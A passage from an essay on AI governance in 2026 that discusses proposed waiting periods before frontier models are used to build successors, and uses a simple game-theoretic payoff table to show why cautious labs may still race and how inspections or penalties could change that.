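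By the end of November, both companies were asking for new rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposed laws to slow it, including one that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required at each threshold. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), OpenAI complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals follow similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost".

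Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version of the waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making AI more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly small and supposes that six more generations might separate today's models from dangerous ones. Six 14-day waits would total at most 12 weeks. The proposed law would add 12 to 18 months over the same six generations, which suggests that a state could slow development much more than one company acting alone.

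The US government had not imposed such a wait. It has the power to restrict training at home, just as it had the power to restrict chip sales abroad, so letting companies set their own pace is also a decision. Because no state tried to slow AI, the 2026 record provides little evidence about whether a determined state could.

### Why planning companies can still be hard to steer

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* repeats the industry's usual view that competition drives progress. Competition can also prevent companies from getting an outcome they all want. Suppose a laboratory values the possible outcomes as follows, with higher numbers better:

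| | All rivals slow down | At least one rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory slows down | 4 | 1 |
| The laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

This laboratory would like everyone to slow down. If *p* is the chance that all its rivals will do so, slowing down is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*) on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better only if *p* is more than one half.

If a laboratory has three rivals and each has an 80 per cent chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, the chance that all three keep it is 0.8³, or 51 per cent, which is just enough to make slowing down the better choice. If two equally reliable Chinese developers also matter, the chance falls to 33 per cent and the laboratory should race. Every company in this example plans carefully and prefers a slower pace, yet they all race. If inspections raised each rival's reliability to 90 per cent, the chance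 with five rivals would be 59 per cent, and slowing down would again be the better choice.

Outside evaluators could therefore matter more than their small numbers suggest, if they have enough access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi says he thinks the laboratories have not given them the full access they promised, because companies also want to protect trade secrets.

Amodei argues that competition can also spread caution. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become more interested in it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

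Inspection is not enough if racing alone is the most attractive outcome. If the 3 in the table were a 5, racing would be better by one point whatever the rivals did. A penalty worth more than one point would reverse that. Amodei makes a similar case for binding law, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, arguing that a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. But a US penalty would bind only companies within reach of US law. The closer Chinese developers are to the frontier, the less a slowdown in the United States alone would slow the whole field.
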